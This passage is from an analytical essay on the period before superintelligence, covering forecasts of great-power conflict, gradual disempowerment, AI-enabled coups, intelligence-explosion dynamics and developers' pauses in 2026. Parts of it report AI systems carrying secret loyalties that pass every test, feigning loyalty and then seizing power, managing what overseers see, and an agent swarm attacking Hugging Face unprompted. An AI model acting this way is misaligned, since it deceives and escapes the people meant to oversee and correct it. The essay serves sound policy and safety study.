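The political forecasts have been less accurate. By early 2026 no single company dominated as OpenBrain does in the story, and the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) offers a new scenario in which two rivals are only a month behind the leader. The story also had China starting to merge its AI research in mid-2026, but Chinese developers still compete with one another. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes a Chinese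 government whose authority over AI is split among many ministries and agencies, none clearly empowered to judge the risks of the most advanced models.

Diplomacy has also started sooner than in the story. The two governments planned talks for September 2026, though the Center for American Progress warned beforehand against expecting a treaty. In the story, China's diplomatic approaches still had produced nothing by August 2027. A government that has talked about the danger for a year may react differently when a sprint begins.

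These results are weak evidence about whether a sprint would break the calm. People who forecast spending well may not be able to forecast how a president will treat a rival, and the dates for the predicted events that matter most for order, starting with the theft of Agent-2 in February 2027, have not yet arrived.

### Putting odds on the outcome

One forecaster has estimated the odds of three outcomes. The forecaster gives about a 17% chance to a unipolar outcome, in which one nation gains a decisive strategic advantage and uses it to control the future, and about 25% to a multipolar outcome, in which no nation gains such an advantage this century. The remaining 58% or so goes to a catastrophe in which humanity dies or loses control of its future.

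The percentages come from three guesses:

- The leading project aims for dominance with probability 2/3, and otherwise for a shared outcome.
- A bid for dominance avoids catastrophe with probability 1/4, because secrecy and haste leave little room for safety.
- An attempt at a shared outcome avoids it with probability 3/4.

The probability of a unipolar outcome is 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/6, and the probability of a multipolar one is 1/3 × 3/4 = 1/4. The remaining 7/12 is the probability of catastrophe.

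The forecaster gives reasons for thinking a bid for dominance is more dangerous, but no data for any of the three figures, so the calculation states one person's beliefs clearly but shouldn't be treated as a measurement. The chance of catastrophe falls from 58% to 50% if the leading project is equally likely to choose either path, and to about 42% if it still prefers dominance but has an even chance of surviving the attempt.

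The 58% is also not the chance that society breaks down beforehand. A secret project could end in catastrophe while shops and courts are still open, and a peaceful shared outcome could follow a terrifying standoff in which nuclear powers discover a secret project and force its owners to open it to them. The forecaster does think such standoffs would probably be dangerous. For example, intelligence chiefs might tell a president that a rival will be able to disable the country's nuclear weapons within three months. The forecaster expects tension worse than at the peak of the Cold War, which would make both accidents and a deliberate first strike more likely.

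Another writer expects most other countries to look for protection. As the likely winner became clearer, governments would rush to ally with it in return for some say over its superintelligence. That would upset existing alliances even without any fighting. A country that had backed the losing side might prefer to slow the leader down, and nuclear-armed states could threaten much worse. The writer puts the chance that these tensions end in a global nuclear war at more than 5%, which is another guess.

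The critic who wants a ban is far more confident. The critic sees three dangers, all made worse by competition to be first. The great powers may fight. If they don't, hurried developers may build a superintelligence that kills everyone. If developers do control it, whoever holds it may rule permanently. The list is close to Katzke and Futerman's, but the critic is "very confident" that a superpower that sees itself losing will commit open acts of war. The critic also thinks a private company has no chance of keeping its project, because its own government or a foreign one would take it over, expropriating the Anthropic shareholder before superintelligence exists.

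Readers raised good objections. One thought the argument left out the friction, uncertainty and dislike of risk that shape real policy. Another noted that the competition that is said to doom every other plan would also strain a ban, because any state could gain by secretly breaking it. A strong motive isn't enough to support the claim about war. Leaders must also recognise their situation and agree on a response that has some chance of working.

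### Would anyone act in time?

It is already doubtful that leaders agree on the stakes. The Council on Foreign Relations predicted that the power of AI would become undeniable during 2026, but people who accept that AI is powerful can still disagree about what follows from it. According to AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, many sceptics of a slowdown argue that America has to race because it couldn't check whether China had stopped. Others mainly fear that nobody will be able to control the systems.

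Both fears give a leader a reason to stop others from sprinting, but only a leader who thinks superintelligence will obey its owner has a reason to sprint. If every government came to fear that superintelligence would obey nobody, the race might end. If only the country that was behind had this fear, an attack would become more likely, because that country would expect to lose everything even if its rival meant no harm.

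A rival also has to notice the sprint. Katzke and Futerman are probably right that nobody can hide the construction of an enormous data centre, but a change in how one is used is much easier to hide. A data centre looks the same from a satellite whether its chips are used to answer customers' questions or to design the next model. In the *AI 2027* scenario, OpenBrain runs 250,000 copies of its AI researcher in June 2027 on 6% of its computing power and uses another 25% for experiments. China knows about Agent-4 in the story because it has a spy, whom American officials catch in August.

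A government that can't see inside AI companies may miss a real sprint, or may mistake something else for one, such as a company withdrawing a product for repairs and moving the computers to other work. False alarms matter because, as the numbered argument shows, a mistaken belief can start a war as easily as a correct one.

A short final stretch gives a rival a stronger motive to act but less time to do it. Leaders would have to believe their analysts, choose targets, consult allies and accept the risk of nuclear retaliation, all on disputed evidence about a machine that doesn't exist yet. Many would wait for better information. The forecaster who gave the 58% figure describes a version of this in which the leading state offers token concessions, other states underestimate the danger, and the leading state uses the extra months to finish. The forecaster also recalls that foreign governments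 didn't carry out inspections until two years after a defector exposed the Soviet Union's illegal biological weapons programme.

There is also some evidence for panic. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to transformative AI in which the states that fell behind regularly turned to military conflict. But players in a war game know from the start what the game is about, and they don't have to live with the result. The game is therefore evidence of how people may act once they accept the stakes, but not of how long a real cabinet would take to accept them.

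If the last stretch takes nine months, paralysis seems at least as likely as panic. In *AI 2027*, the Pentagon starts planning strikes in August, but superintelligence arrives in December and the strikes are never launched. A stretch of two or three years would carry a greater risk of attack, because a government could see itself falling behind and still have time to prepare one. A government that expected a nine-month sprint could also be dangerous if it decided to act before the sprint started, when the evidence would be weakest and a mistake most likely.

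## The view that institutions will survive in form while control moves elsewhere

At the end of *AI 2027*, Congress and the newspapers are still at work, but Agent-5 manages what OpenBrain's overseers see. People who expect order to survive only in form think real institutions could lose control in a similar way, with or without a sprint to superintelligence, and without anyone repealing a law.

People who hold this view point out that every government so far has relied on soldiers, officials, workers and taxpayers, all of whom can refuse to cooperate. Soldiers can decline to fire on a crowd, clerks can stall, and workers can strike or leave the country. A president who loses an election and wants to stay in office has to find thousands of people willing to help him. If AI can do their work, he needs far fewer. The wording of the constitution stays the same, but many of the people who used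 to enforce it by refusing to cooperate are no longer needed.

The best-known versions of this argument appeared between January and April 2025. They describe the same mechanism and differ mainly on who would end up in control.

### Augustus and the Roman Republic

Rome's republican institutions kept their form after one man took control. In 27 BC Octavian, who had defeated his last rival in a civil war, announced that he was returning the state to the Senate and people of Rome. The Senate gave him the name Augustus and command of the provinces where most of the legions were stationed. Romans still elected consuls, the Senate still debated, and courts still heard disputes about wills and debts. In his own account of his career, Augustus claimed to have held no more legal power than his colleagues in each office. He ruled for four decades, and the historian Tacitus wrote that by the time he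 died, few people were left who had seen the Republic.

The case shows that people will live under hollow institutions for a very long time, and that courts can settle private disputes competently even when they have no power over the ruler. In other ways it is a poor guide to AI. Augustus depended on his soldiers, and taxed citizens' inheritances to pay for the soldiers' retirement. Legions on the Rhine and the Danube mutinied over pay and length of service within weeks of his death, and in AD 41 officers of the imperial guard killed the emperor Caligula. A ruler with obedient AI soldiers would have much less to fear from his own army. Romans had also been through about twenty years of civil war before they accepted Augustus, so his reign doesn't show that a peaceful republic can drift into this condition without its citizens noticing.

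### A loss of control that nobody plans

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that institutions could survive in form while control moves elsewhere, even without a sudden jump in AI capabilities or any AI system that seeks power. Large social systems stay roughly in line with people's interests partly because people deliberately influence them, by voting, striking or boycotting, and partly because the systems can't run without people. This second source of influence is easy to overlook because every society so far has had it.

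The economy is the simplest example. Wages have made up around 60% of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70% of output. Firms mostly make what people want because people earn the money. If AI does the work, wages shrink and firms sell more to each other and to whoever owns the AI. A company that insists on human review of every decision loses business to one that doesn't. Companies and students also stop investing in skills they expect AI to acquire, so the change can begin before AI can do the work.

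Culture has also depended on people. An idea that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them, which limited the damage. AI that writes, recommends and keeps people company could spread ideas without that limit. Kulveit and colleagues give the small example of Sydney, a moody and sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, journalists wrote about them, and the text ended up in the training data of later models. Models from other companies could then adopt the same character after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines reproduced it easily.

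As control shifts, government could seem to improve, with less crime and petty corruption and faster public services. But a state that depends on taxes from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them, and AI surveillance could let it stop protests before they start. Politicians would still vote on bills, but they would first ask AI systems what to propose, how to draft it and what the existing law means.

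One objection is that these systems check one another, as when governments regulate markets and voters restrain governments. Kulveit and colleagues reply that a remedy in one system can weaken another. Suppose a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income. This replaces lost wages, but citizens now depend on the state for money, and the state no longer needs their taxes. Similarly, a government that can protect people from manipulative AI content also has more control over what they read about the government.

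*Gradual Disempowerment* distinguishes between a relative loss of power, in which people may live comfortably but have very little influence over what happens, and an absolute loss, in which they struggle to get food or land. Only the relative loss seems likely before superintelligence, and it would be easy to miss because most people might be getting richer.

### The comparison with oil states

Some governments get most of their money from oil or minerals rather than from taxing their citizens' work. In many of these countries, ordinary people have gained little from the wealth, a pattern economists call the resource curse. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) expect AI to have a similar effect. They argue that powerful people and organisations invest in the public because the public earns them money or can threaten their power. AI that replaces labour would remove the first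 reason and weaken the second. For example, a parent might still want a human teacher, but the state would no longer profit from paying for the school.

Drago and Laine suggest watching tax revenue for signs of this. Company taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, while oil supplies about 30% of the Norwegian state's revenue and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. If rich countries' taxes on AI companies and on firms that use AI grow to shares like those of oil, Drago and Laine would conclude that the curse is taking hold.

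The record of oil states is mixed, though. Drago and Laine quote the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who compared Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Both countries had resource income of slightly above $8,000 per person, and each had been under one autocrat since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog think the Omani government spent more on its people because it faced a credible threat of revolt. Norway did better still and now has a national fund worth over $300,000 per citizen, but it was a stable democracy with an honest civil service before it found oil.

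The United States and other rich democracies look more like Norway than like Equatorial Guinea, so the oil record alone gives no strong reason to expect their institutions to lose real power. Drago and Laine reasonably reply that an oil state still needs people to run its ministries and army, and its oil will eventually run out, whereas AI could replace those officials and soldiers and keeps improving. They also think surveillance and cheap autonomous drones would make revolt hopeless, which would remove the pressure that helped Omanis. On this argument, though, the danger comes mainly from automated officials and soldiers, and the change in who pays taxes matters less than the comparison with oil suggests.

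### Coups with few accomplices

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, 2025) describes how one person or a small group could deliberately take power. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but hardly any were in mature democracies, where soldiers stay loyal to the constitution and expect other soldiers to do the same. The report identifies three ways AI could remove this protection.

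AI systems might be openly loyal to one leader. Suppose an army is replacing soldiers with robots during a crisis. The president says the robots should obey him because he is commander-in-chief. The designers train them to follow both the law and the president, but never decide which takes priority when the two conflict. Nobody has broken a law, but some of the robots may now carry out illegal orders that soldiers would have refused.

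The loyalty might also be secret. A chief executive could order the AI systems that do his company's research to make the next model secretly loyal to him, and that model would pass the loyalty on to its successors. Years later the army might buy a descendant that passes every test but is still loyal to him. Forethought judged in 2025 that this would be very hard to do unnoticed, because it takes a lot of skilled technical work by people who might talk. But once AI does that work, there may be few people left who could notice.

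Finally, a few people might have sole use of the strongest systems. Developers already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and they have good safety reasons to keep the most dangerous abilities from the public. When progress is fast, a lead of a few months could be an enormous advantage. Forethought estimates that a leading developer could afford to run millions or billions of copies of its AI by 2030 if AI became as efficient as the human brain. An executive or a president with sole access to such a workforce could use it for hacking, propaganda or finding loopholes in the constitution.

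Much of what Forethought describes would be harder to see than robots surrounding the White House. In one of its scenarios, a head of state puts all advanced AI development under a new agency and keeps the best systems for himself. He uses them to win landslide elections, prosecutes opponents selectively, and stages a cyberattack that he blames on a foreign power to justify emergency powers. He dissolves the legislature only at the end. A leader this strong might prefer to keep it, as Augustus kept the Senate, because a compliant legislature makes his decisions look legitimate.

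A coup leader might be wrong about who is in charge. Forethought points out that if his AI systems only pretend to be loyal, the coup could succeed and the systems could then take power from him.

### Law that AI writes and enforces

AI has begun to enter lawmaking without a coup, and Kolt lists several cases. A Brazilian city used AI to draft a law in 2023, the United Arab Emirates has signalled that it will do the same nationally, and the US Department of Transportation reportedly plans to draft regulations with AI. Some American federal judges have used AI to research cases and draft opinions.

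A court can use AI for drafting and still decide cases itself, but Kolt foresees trouble when AI works too fast or too obscurely for people to follow. Rules could change so often that nobody knows the current law, and judgments could rest on reasoning that no human can check. Because only a few companies make the best models, the same model might also draft a statute and write the court's opinion about it. The separation of powers is supposed to ensure that people who think independently of each other review a law. If legislators and judges rely on the same model, they may repeat its mistakes or bias while believing that they have checked one another.

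Kolt also worries about nearly perfect enforcement. Police and tax offices now miss most small offences, which leaves some room for civil disobedience and for people who want to change a bad law. AI systems could catch almost every offender, and whoever controlled them could choose whom to pursue, though each prosecution might be legal. The law would be enforced more strictly than ever against ordinary people, but perhaps hardly at all against those running the system.

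### How much of this fits into the interval

*Superintelligence and Law* doesn't say when any of this would happen, and the changes described in the other accounts would take very different amounts of time. The tax base can't shift to AI companies until AI has replaced a large share of workers. Drago and Laine expect companies to start by hiring fewer junior staff, then cut more senior jobs as each new model arrives, and they accept that regulation, unions, high costs and sceptical managers could slow this down. On Narayanan and Kapoor's view, it would take decades longer. Institutions also change slowly even after incentives do, and *The Intelligence Curse* claims only that incentives shape societies in the long run. Kulveit and colleagues cite South Korea and Taiwan as cases where a state's need for educated citizens helped to produce democracy, but that took two generations. Institutions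 may fall apart faster than they develop, but they are very unlikely to do so within a year.

The researcher Andrew Critch, whom Kulveit and colleagues quote, makes one of the gloomiest forecasts, and he also expects the process to take years. He sees a 50% chance that humanity will gradually cede control to AGI and die out as a result, and he puts 40 of those 50 percentage points between 2030 and 2040. Most of what Critch and Kulveit describe would happen after superintelligence arrives if it follows near-AGI within a year or two, but much of it could happen before then if the gap is ten or twenty years.

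Coups could be quicker, but some routes to one would still take time. An army has to test, buy and build robots before anyone can misuse them, and a secret loyalty built into an AI has to persist through several generations of models and then through military purchasing. Sole access to a powerful system requires none of these steps and could matter within months, though a leader who had it would still have to get what they wanted from human voters, judges and generals.

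Control may shift fastest through advice. Ministers and judges can start relying on an AI system without laying anyone off, and because it will usually be right, overruling it will come to seem reckless. In *AI 2027*, senior officials depend on Agent-5 within weeks of getting it. Real officials might take longer, but a year or two seems enough for many of them to stop forming their own judgments on technical questions, including questions about AI.

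Control could also move by default if the interval is very short. If a developer goes from near-AGI to superintelligence in nine months, its leaders may make the important decisions before a legislature has held hearings. The soldiers and officials would all still be human and able to refuse orders, but that would not act as a check, because nobody would have asked them to do anything.

### Would voters, courts and rival AI systems resist?

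People may resist this shift of control. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises accounts like Kulveit's for showing society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. Historically, people have organised against technologies, reinterpreted them and redirected them. People also act on their expectations. A bank can fail because its customers wrongly believe it will, and people who expect to lose control to AI may act long before they lose it. Jedlička calls the resulting upheaval a "social singularity", which the approach of superintelligence could cause even if superintelligence never arrived.

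The complaint is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance. They argue that a country which limits AI to protect its citizens' influence will fall behind countries that don't, and that companies will look for ways around the limits. Still, Jedlička is right that opponents do very little in their account. Voters are strongest early in the interval, when the officials who count the votes and the soldiers who guard the buildings are still people. Rules made then might last. However, his argument is no reason to expect calm, because it implies open conflict instead of a quiet loss of control.

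Rival AI systems could help prevent a coup. Forethought agrees that a small group would struggle to take over a country where everyone had equally capable AI. It recommends that developers share their systems' abilities with auditors and legislators, and that armies use several independent suppliers. But rising costs or a government takeover could leave only one leading developer. Competition also would not stop gradual disempowerment, because it pushes companies and states to replace people. If a government lets many developers compete, a coup becomes harder but disempowerment may speed up. Merging the developers into a single project might slow disempowerment, but it would give a few officials the sole access to powerful AI that Forethought fears.

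Courts have always depended on others to carry out their orders. In one of Forethought's scenarios, judges under pressure from a popular president allow him to replace civil servants with AI that puts his instructions first. But AI could instead strengthen the courts, because an AI official trained to obey the law and refuse illegal orders from anyone would be harder to bribe or frighten than a human one. Forethought wants developers to train their systems this way, though it admits that it may be unclear what an AI should do when a president and a court disagree about what is legal. Kolt notes that, at the start of 2026, obeying the law was not among the absolute limits in the document Anthropic uses to shape Claude's behaviour. Amodei has said that such documents could in principle open with a section that overrides everything else, but no law yet requires a company to include the courts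 in that section.

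## How long the interval lasts, and who can see what is happening

Much of the disagreement between the three positions is about how long the interval will last. In five years a country can hold an election, pass a law, discover that it doesn't work and amend it, whereas in three months its legislature may only have time to hold a hearing. People who expect a long interval therefore have more reason to trust institutions to adjust. In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree.

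In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 happening ten times faster. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that if the Americans had had to decide within a day, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". Because people would not speed up along with the technology, MacAskill and Moorhouse offer a second version, in which technology advances at its normal rate but everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

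They think something like this will probably happen. Once AI can do the work of human researchers, they expect a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Mathematics and computer science would move fastest, while slow or expensive experiments would hold back drug development and particle physics. AI research is computer science, but it also depends on very expensive experiments.

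### When AI research speeds itself up

Automating AI research doesn't guarantee an intelligence explosion. Suppose a developer has a fixed number of chips and AI does all its research. If a software improvement makes the AI twice as efficient, the developer can run twice as many AI researchers on the same chips. But researchers tend to find the easy improvements first, so the next doubling takes more work. If each doubling takes one and a half times as much work as the last, twice as many researchers finish it in three quarters of the time. When the first doubling takes 12 months, the second takes 9 and the third a little under 7, and progress keeps accelerating. If each doubling instead takes three times as much work as the last, the first three take 12, 18 and 27 months, and progress slows down even though AI does all the research.

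In this simple model, research accelerates if each doubling of software efficiency takes less than twice as much work as the one before. In the accelerating case, the model gives infinitely many doublings within four years. Software efficiency has a limit, so the doublings would have to stop, but software could improve a great deal before then.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also count the growth that comes from developers buying more chips. On the trends of early 2025, running a model of a given ability became about ten times more efficient each year, and the computing power available for running models grew about 2.5-fold. Together these trends would let the number of AI researchers grow 25-fold a year, while human research effort grows by about 4%. Improvements made after a model's main training could raise the figure to 75-fold. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect some of these trends to slow, but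 think the largest training runs could still grow about 10,000-fold before they reach limits on electric power and other inputs.

These figures measure how much thinking AI could do, and a 25-fold increase in thinking may produce a much smaller increase in discoveries. In 2025, Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, also of Forethought, tried to estimate the effect on AI progress itself. They gave about a 60% chance that fully automated AI research would fit more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would fit more than ten years of progress into the same period.

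The main objection to a fast intelligence explosion is that researchers have to test their ideas, and testing needs chips. If a team spends half its time thinking and writing code and the other half waiting for experiments to finish, infinitely fast AI researchers would only double its speed. For the team to go ten times faster, waiting could take at most a tenth of the original total time. Supporters of a fast explosion reply that better researchers would also shorten the waiting, by choosing more informative experiments or learning the same lesson from smaller ones. That is plausible up to a point, but some techniques only show their value in very large models, and a developer can't get a new chip factory through better thinking alone.

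### What the developers' own figures show

By May 2026 Claude was writing over 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its own systems, up from single digits before early 2025, according to a Fudan University summary of a company document. Anthropic's engineers were also merging about eight times as much code each quarter as in 2024. Yet Anthropic has found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress. If a shortage of code had been the main constraint, the company should now be moving several times faster. The lack of a doubling is roughly what we would expect if the objection about experiments is right. Cunningham and others likewise concluded in September 2026 that the loops by which AI improves AI were not yet self-sustaining.

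The two leading American developers explain the recent acceleration differently. In September, Anthropic's Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was increasingly able to build the next generation of AI. OpenAI also reports a steep acceleration in 2026, but attributes it mostly to long-term research and spending on computing power, and only partly to automation (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*). Its claim covers only pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Both developers could be right about their own companies, but outsiders can't easily check either explanation.

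OpenAI based its claim on a measurement that its chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on November 22. A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next. To score a model, OpenAI takes the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that really did come next, averages this over text the model hasn't seen, and reverses the sign:

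score = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ

Here *N* is the number of tokens and *p*ᵢ is the probability the model gave to the *i*-th correct token. A lower score means better predictions. GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99, and GPT-4 scored about 0.91. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of about 37%, and a recent model that scored 0.76 typically gave it about 47%.

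Pachocki says the model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, though the gain looks modest. OpenAI had been giving its models open problems for over a year, and after the upgrade, answers to long-standing questions arrived one after another in a single Slack thread. He thinks AI research could go the same way, with a rapid series of fundamental advances in pretraining "as soon as 2027". He also expects new abilities to appear at scores between 0.68 and 0.70, but says OpenAI doesn't know what they will be and may not be testing for them.

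The evidence from late 2026 suggests that AI is speeding up AI research but hasn't yet set off an intelligence explosion. It is much less reassuring about 2027. In mathematics, the rush of solutions followed an upgrade to one model, and a similar jump in AI research would leave very little time for Christiano's gradual warning signs to appear.

### What a lead of four months is worth

Suppose the leading developer is four months ahead of its nearest rival when AI takes over its research. By the time the rival reaches that point, the leader will have made forty months' worth of progress at the old pace if its research runs ten times faster, or eight months' worth if it runs twice as fast. Eight months of progress is more like an ordinary upgrade, but forty months is nearly the gap between GPT-2 and GPT-4, which OpenAI released about four years apart. GPT-2 wrote grammatical sentences that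 meant almost nothing, and GPT-4 could answer sophisticated questions about law and science.

A tenfold speed-up would arrive gradually. If the pace rose steadily from normal to ten times normal over the four months, the leader would make 22 months of progress. The rival would still be only four months behind by the calendar, and it could then speed up as well, or steal the leader's model and close the gap at once. The danger for the rival is the period when the leader's systems are far better than its own and the leader could use them against it.

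Institutions would also struggle to keep up. The table gives a slow and a fast example of a court case, a statute and a treaty, and shows how much progress AI would make, at ten times the old pace, in the time each one took.

| Process | Time taken | Progress at ten times the old pace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US government's search monopoly case against Google, filing to ruling on liability (2020–2024) | 3 years 9 months | 38 years |
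| Pentagon Papers case, filing to Supreme Court ruling (1971) | 15 days | 5 months |
| EU's AI Act, proposal to entry into force (2021–2024) | 3 years 3 months | 33 years |
| USA PATRIOT Act, September 11 attacks to signature (2001) | 45 days | 15 months |
| First US–Soviet arms limitation agreements (SALT I), opening of talks to signature (1969–1972) | 2 years 6 months | 25 years |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty, opening of the Moscow talks to entry into force (1963) | 87 days | 29 months |

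The fast examples show that institutions can hurry, but in each case something made speed easier. The Supreme Court had to answer a narrow question about documents that already existed. Congress passed the PATRIOT Act after an attack that everyone had seen, and many members voted without reading the final text. The Moscow negotiators finished quickly in part because their governments had been discussing a test ban since 1958.

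A government facing a sudden jump in AI research might be unprepared and have no visible emergency to respond to. If research only doubled in speed, a law that took as long as the AI Act would arrive after six and a half years' worth of progress at the earlier pace, instead of 33. Lawmakers would still be late, but they might recognise the technology they were regulating.

### What outsiders can see

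The public mostly learns what AI can do when a company releases a model, and by then the company may have had it for months. Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026, and Amodei later said the company had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" as a result, according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that by the end of November the company had paused the general release of new advanced models. OpenAI has published scores for an internal model that predicts text noticeably better than GPT-6.2.

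A developer can use an unreleased model for research, so the strongest systems may be improving their successors while everyone else judges progress by older ones. A pause in releases could make the interval look calmer than it is. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Amodei wants a law that would also cover unreleased models. Under his proposal, companies would assess the risks before training a new model or using it internally, and regulators could block either step.

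OpenAI's scores give outsiders a slightly better view of its pretraining. Developers normally treat such figures as trade secrets, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* notes that none are available from other laboratories. Pachocki wants developers to agree on limits based partly on these scores, and to stay within them until they can monitor their systems better. But companies divide text into tokens differently and train on different data, so their scores are hard to compare.

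The score can also miss a great deal of progress. Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 score about the same, though OpenAI released them almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later stages of training, especially from teaching models to reason. A government that watched only this score would have concluded that there was very little progress.

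Evaluators working inside the companies could see more. Amodei's September essay committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, independent experts who get much the same access as employees and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Banks have had similar arrangements with resident supervisors. Anthropic has since started working with such evaluators, but Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says they haven't received full access because the companies want to protect their intellectual property. Evaluators with real access would be the outsiders best placed to notice that a company had moved its computers from serving customers to automated research. They might still do little to reassure Beijing, which has no obvious reason to trust experts who work inside an American company.

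Secrecy could keep the peace for a while, since a government can't panic about a system it doesn't know about. But foreign governments already know that developers keep their best models to themselves for months, so they have to guess how far ahead those models are, and military planners who fear a surprise will tend to guess high. Better security can make these guesses less accurate. Anthropic has built restricted computing clusters to protect its most sensitive models from theft. This is sensible, because theft would give a rival the technology, but it can also shut out spies who could have reported that no sprint was under way.

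Openness is also risky, because a Chinese official who reads OpenAI's figures may be alarmed by the steep acceleration and the forecast of an avalanche next year. But the official would at least be reacting to real figures, and the two governments could discuss a limit based on them. On balance, partial disclosure seems safer than secrecy, especially if it starts well before anyone suspects a final sprint.

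### The pauses and delays of 2026

Developers could lengthen the interval themselves, and in 2026 they began to slow down in small ways. In September OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security. It later said the pause came at a "real competitive cost", according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question*. Earlier that month Pachocki had argued for restraint. *An Alien Mind* (Mowshowitz, 2026) paraphrases him as saying that OpenAI would hold back further scaling on its own when necessary, but could not solve the problem alone.

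In his September essay, Amodei called for embedded evaluators, then for developers in democratic countries to coordinate on limits, and finally for coordination with authoritarian governments. He had been persuaded by the faster progress since the summer and by an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

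On November 30 he went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), proposing legislation and describing what Anthropic was already doing. Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November until January at the earliest, to improve its security and the model's alignment. It had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work and was moving more than 100 others. Smaller-scale research continues during the delay and will make up some of the lost time, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Amodei said he would extend the delay if security wasn't good enough by January.

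The delay is probably real, because Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus about a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk. But nobody outside Anthropic can check the dates directly. Tech Trenches complains that only Anthropic knows when it originally meant to start and decides when it is ready.

Anthropic also promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art, it will not use that model for research to make future models more capable. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer so inadequate that he is nearly speechless. He assumes, optimistically in his view, that an intelligence explosion would take six more generations of Claude to reach a dangerous level. The six waits would total 84 days.

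Amodei's suggested law is more substantial and could require a wait of 60 to 90 days, as Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* reports. Over six generations, that adds up to 12 to 18 months, which is enough time for a legislature to act, but not for most treaties. The real gain would be smaller, because developers could keep using the previous model for the research during each wait. Anthropic's version also exempts safety work, and Anthropic decides which research counts as safety.

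A few hours after Amodei's essay appeared, Sam Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, used OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* to call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Such limits could affect the interval much more, because if every developer kept to a low enough limit, the interval could last as long as society wanted. Altman would let the limits rise as safety measures improve and as people become more capable. But OpenAI hasn't said where the limit should be, and it also says it would be imperative to keep building smarter AI.

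Both companies' promises leave the hardest judgment to the companies themselves. Amodei says he would stop if he came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, and OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control. Mowshowitz doubts that Amodei would recognise such a situation in time and then stop. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when it offered to help set the pace. Karpf thinks regulation has to change the incentives that drive all the companies.

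Anthropic's shareholders are part of those incentives. The company's value had fallen from $2 trillion on its first day of trading to around $1.3 trillion by the end of November, and a longer delay might cost them more. So far investors don't seem to mind. The shares rose about 7% on the morning the delay made headlines, though index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

The delays of 2026 show that developers will give up some time while progress is still fairly slow and their rivals are making similar gestures. During an intelligence explosion, they would give up far more progress by pausing. At ten times the old pace, a developer that halted for six weeks would lose about fourteen months of progress at the old rate. Even at the present pace, Anthropic can't repeat such delays often without losing its lead over China. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym,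 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American developers are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is about an eighth to a quarter of that lead.

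## Whether a rival state would attack rather than wait

If American developers are six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones when AI takes over AI research, the Chinese government may conclude that it will be far weaker in a year. It could then consider a preventive attack, meaning one made before its position worsens. The targets might be data centres, chip factories, power lines or researchers.

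War wastes lives and money, so two governments that could foresee its result would do better to agree to that result without fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) proposes reasons why they sometimes fight anyway. One is that each side may misjudge the other's strength and have an incentive to bluff about its own. Another is the commitment problem, in which a deal fails because one side cannot credibly promise to keep it after becoming stronger. The United States could offer China a share in decisions about superintelligence, but China would be relying on that promise when it no longer had the means to enforce it.

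### How large the shift has to be

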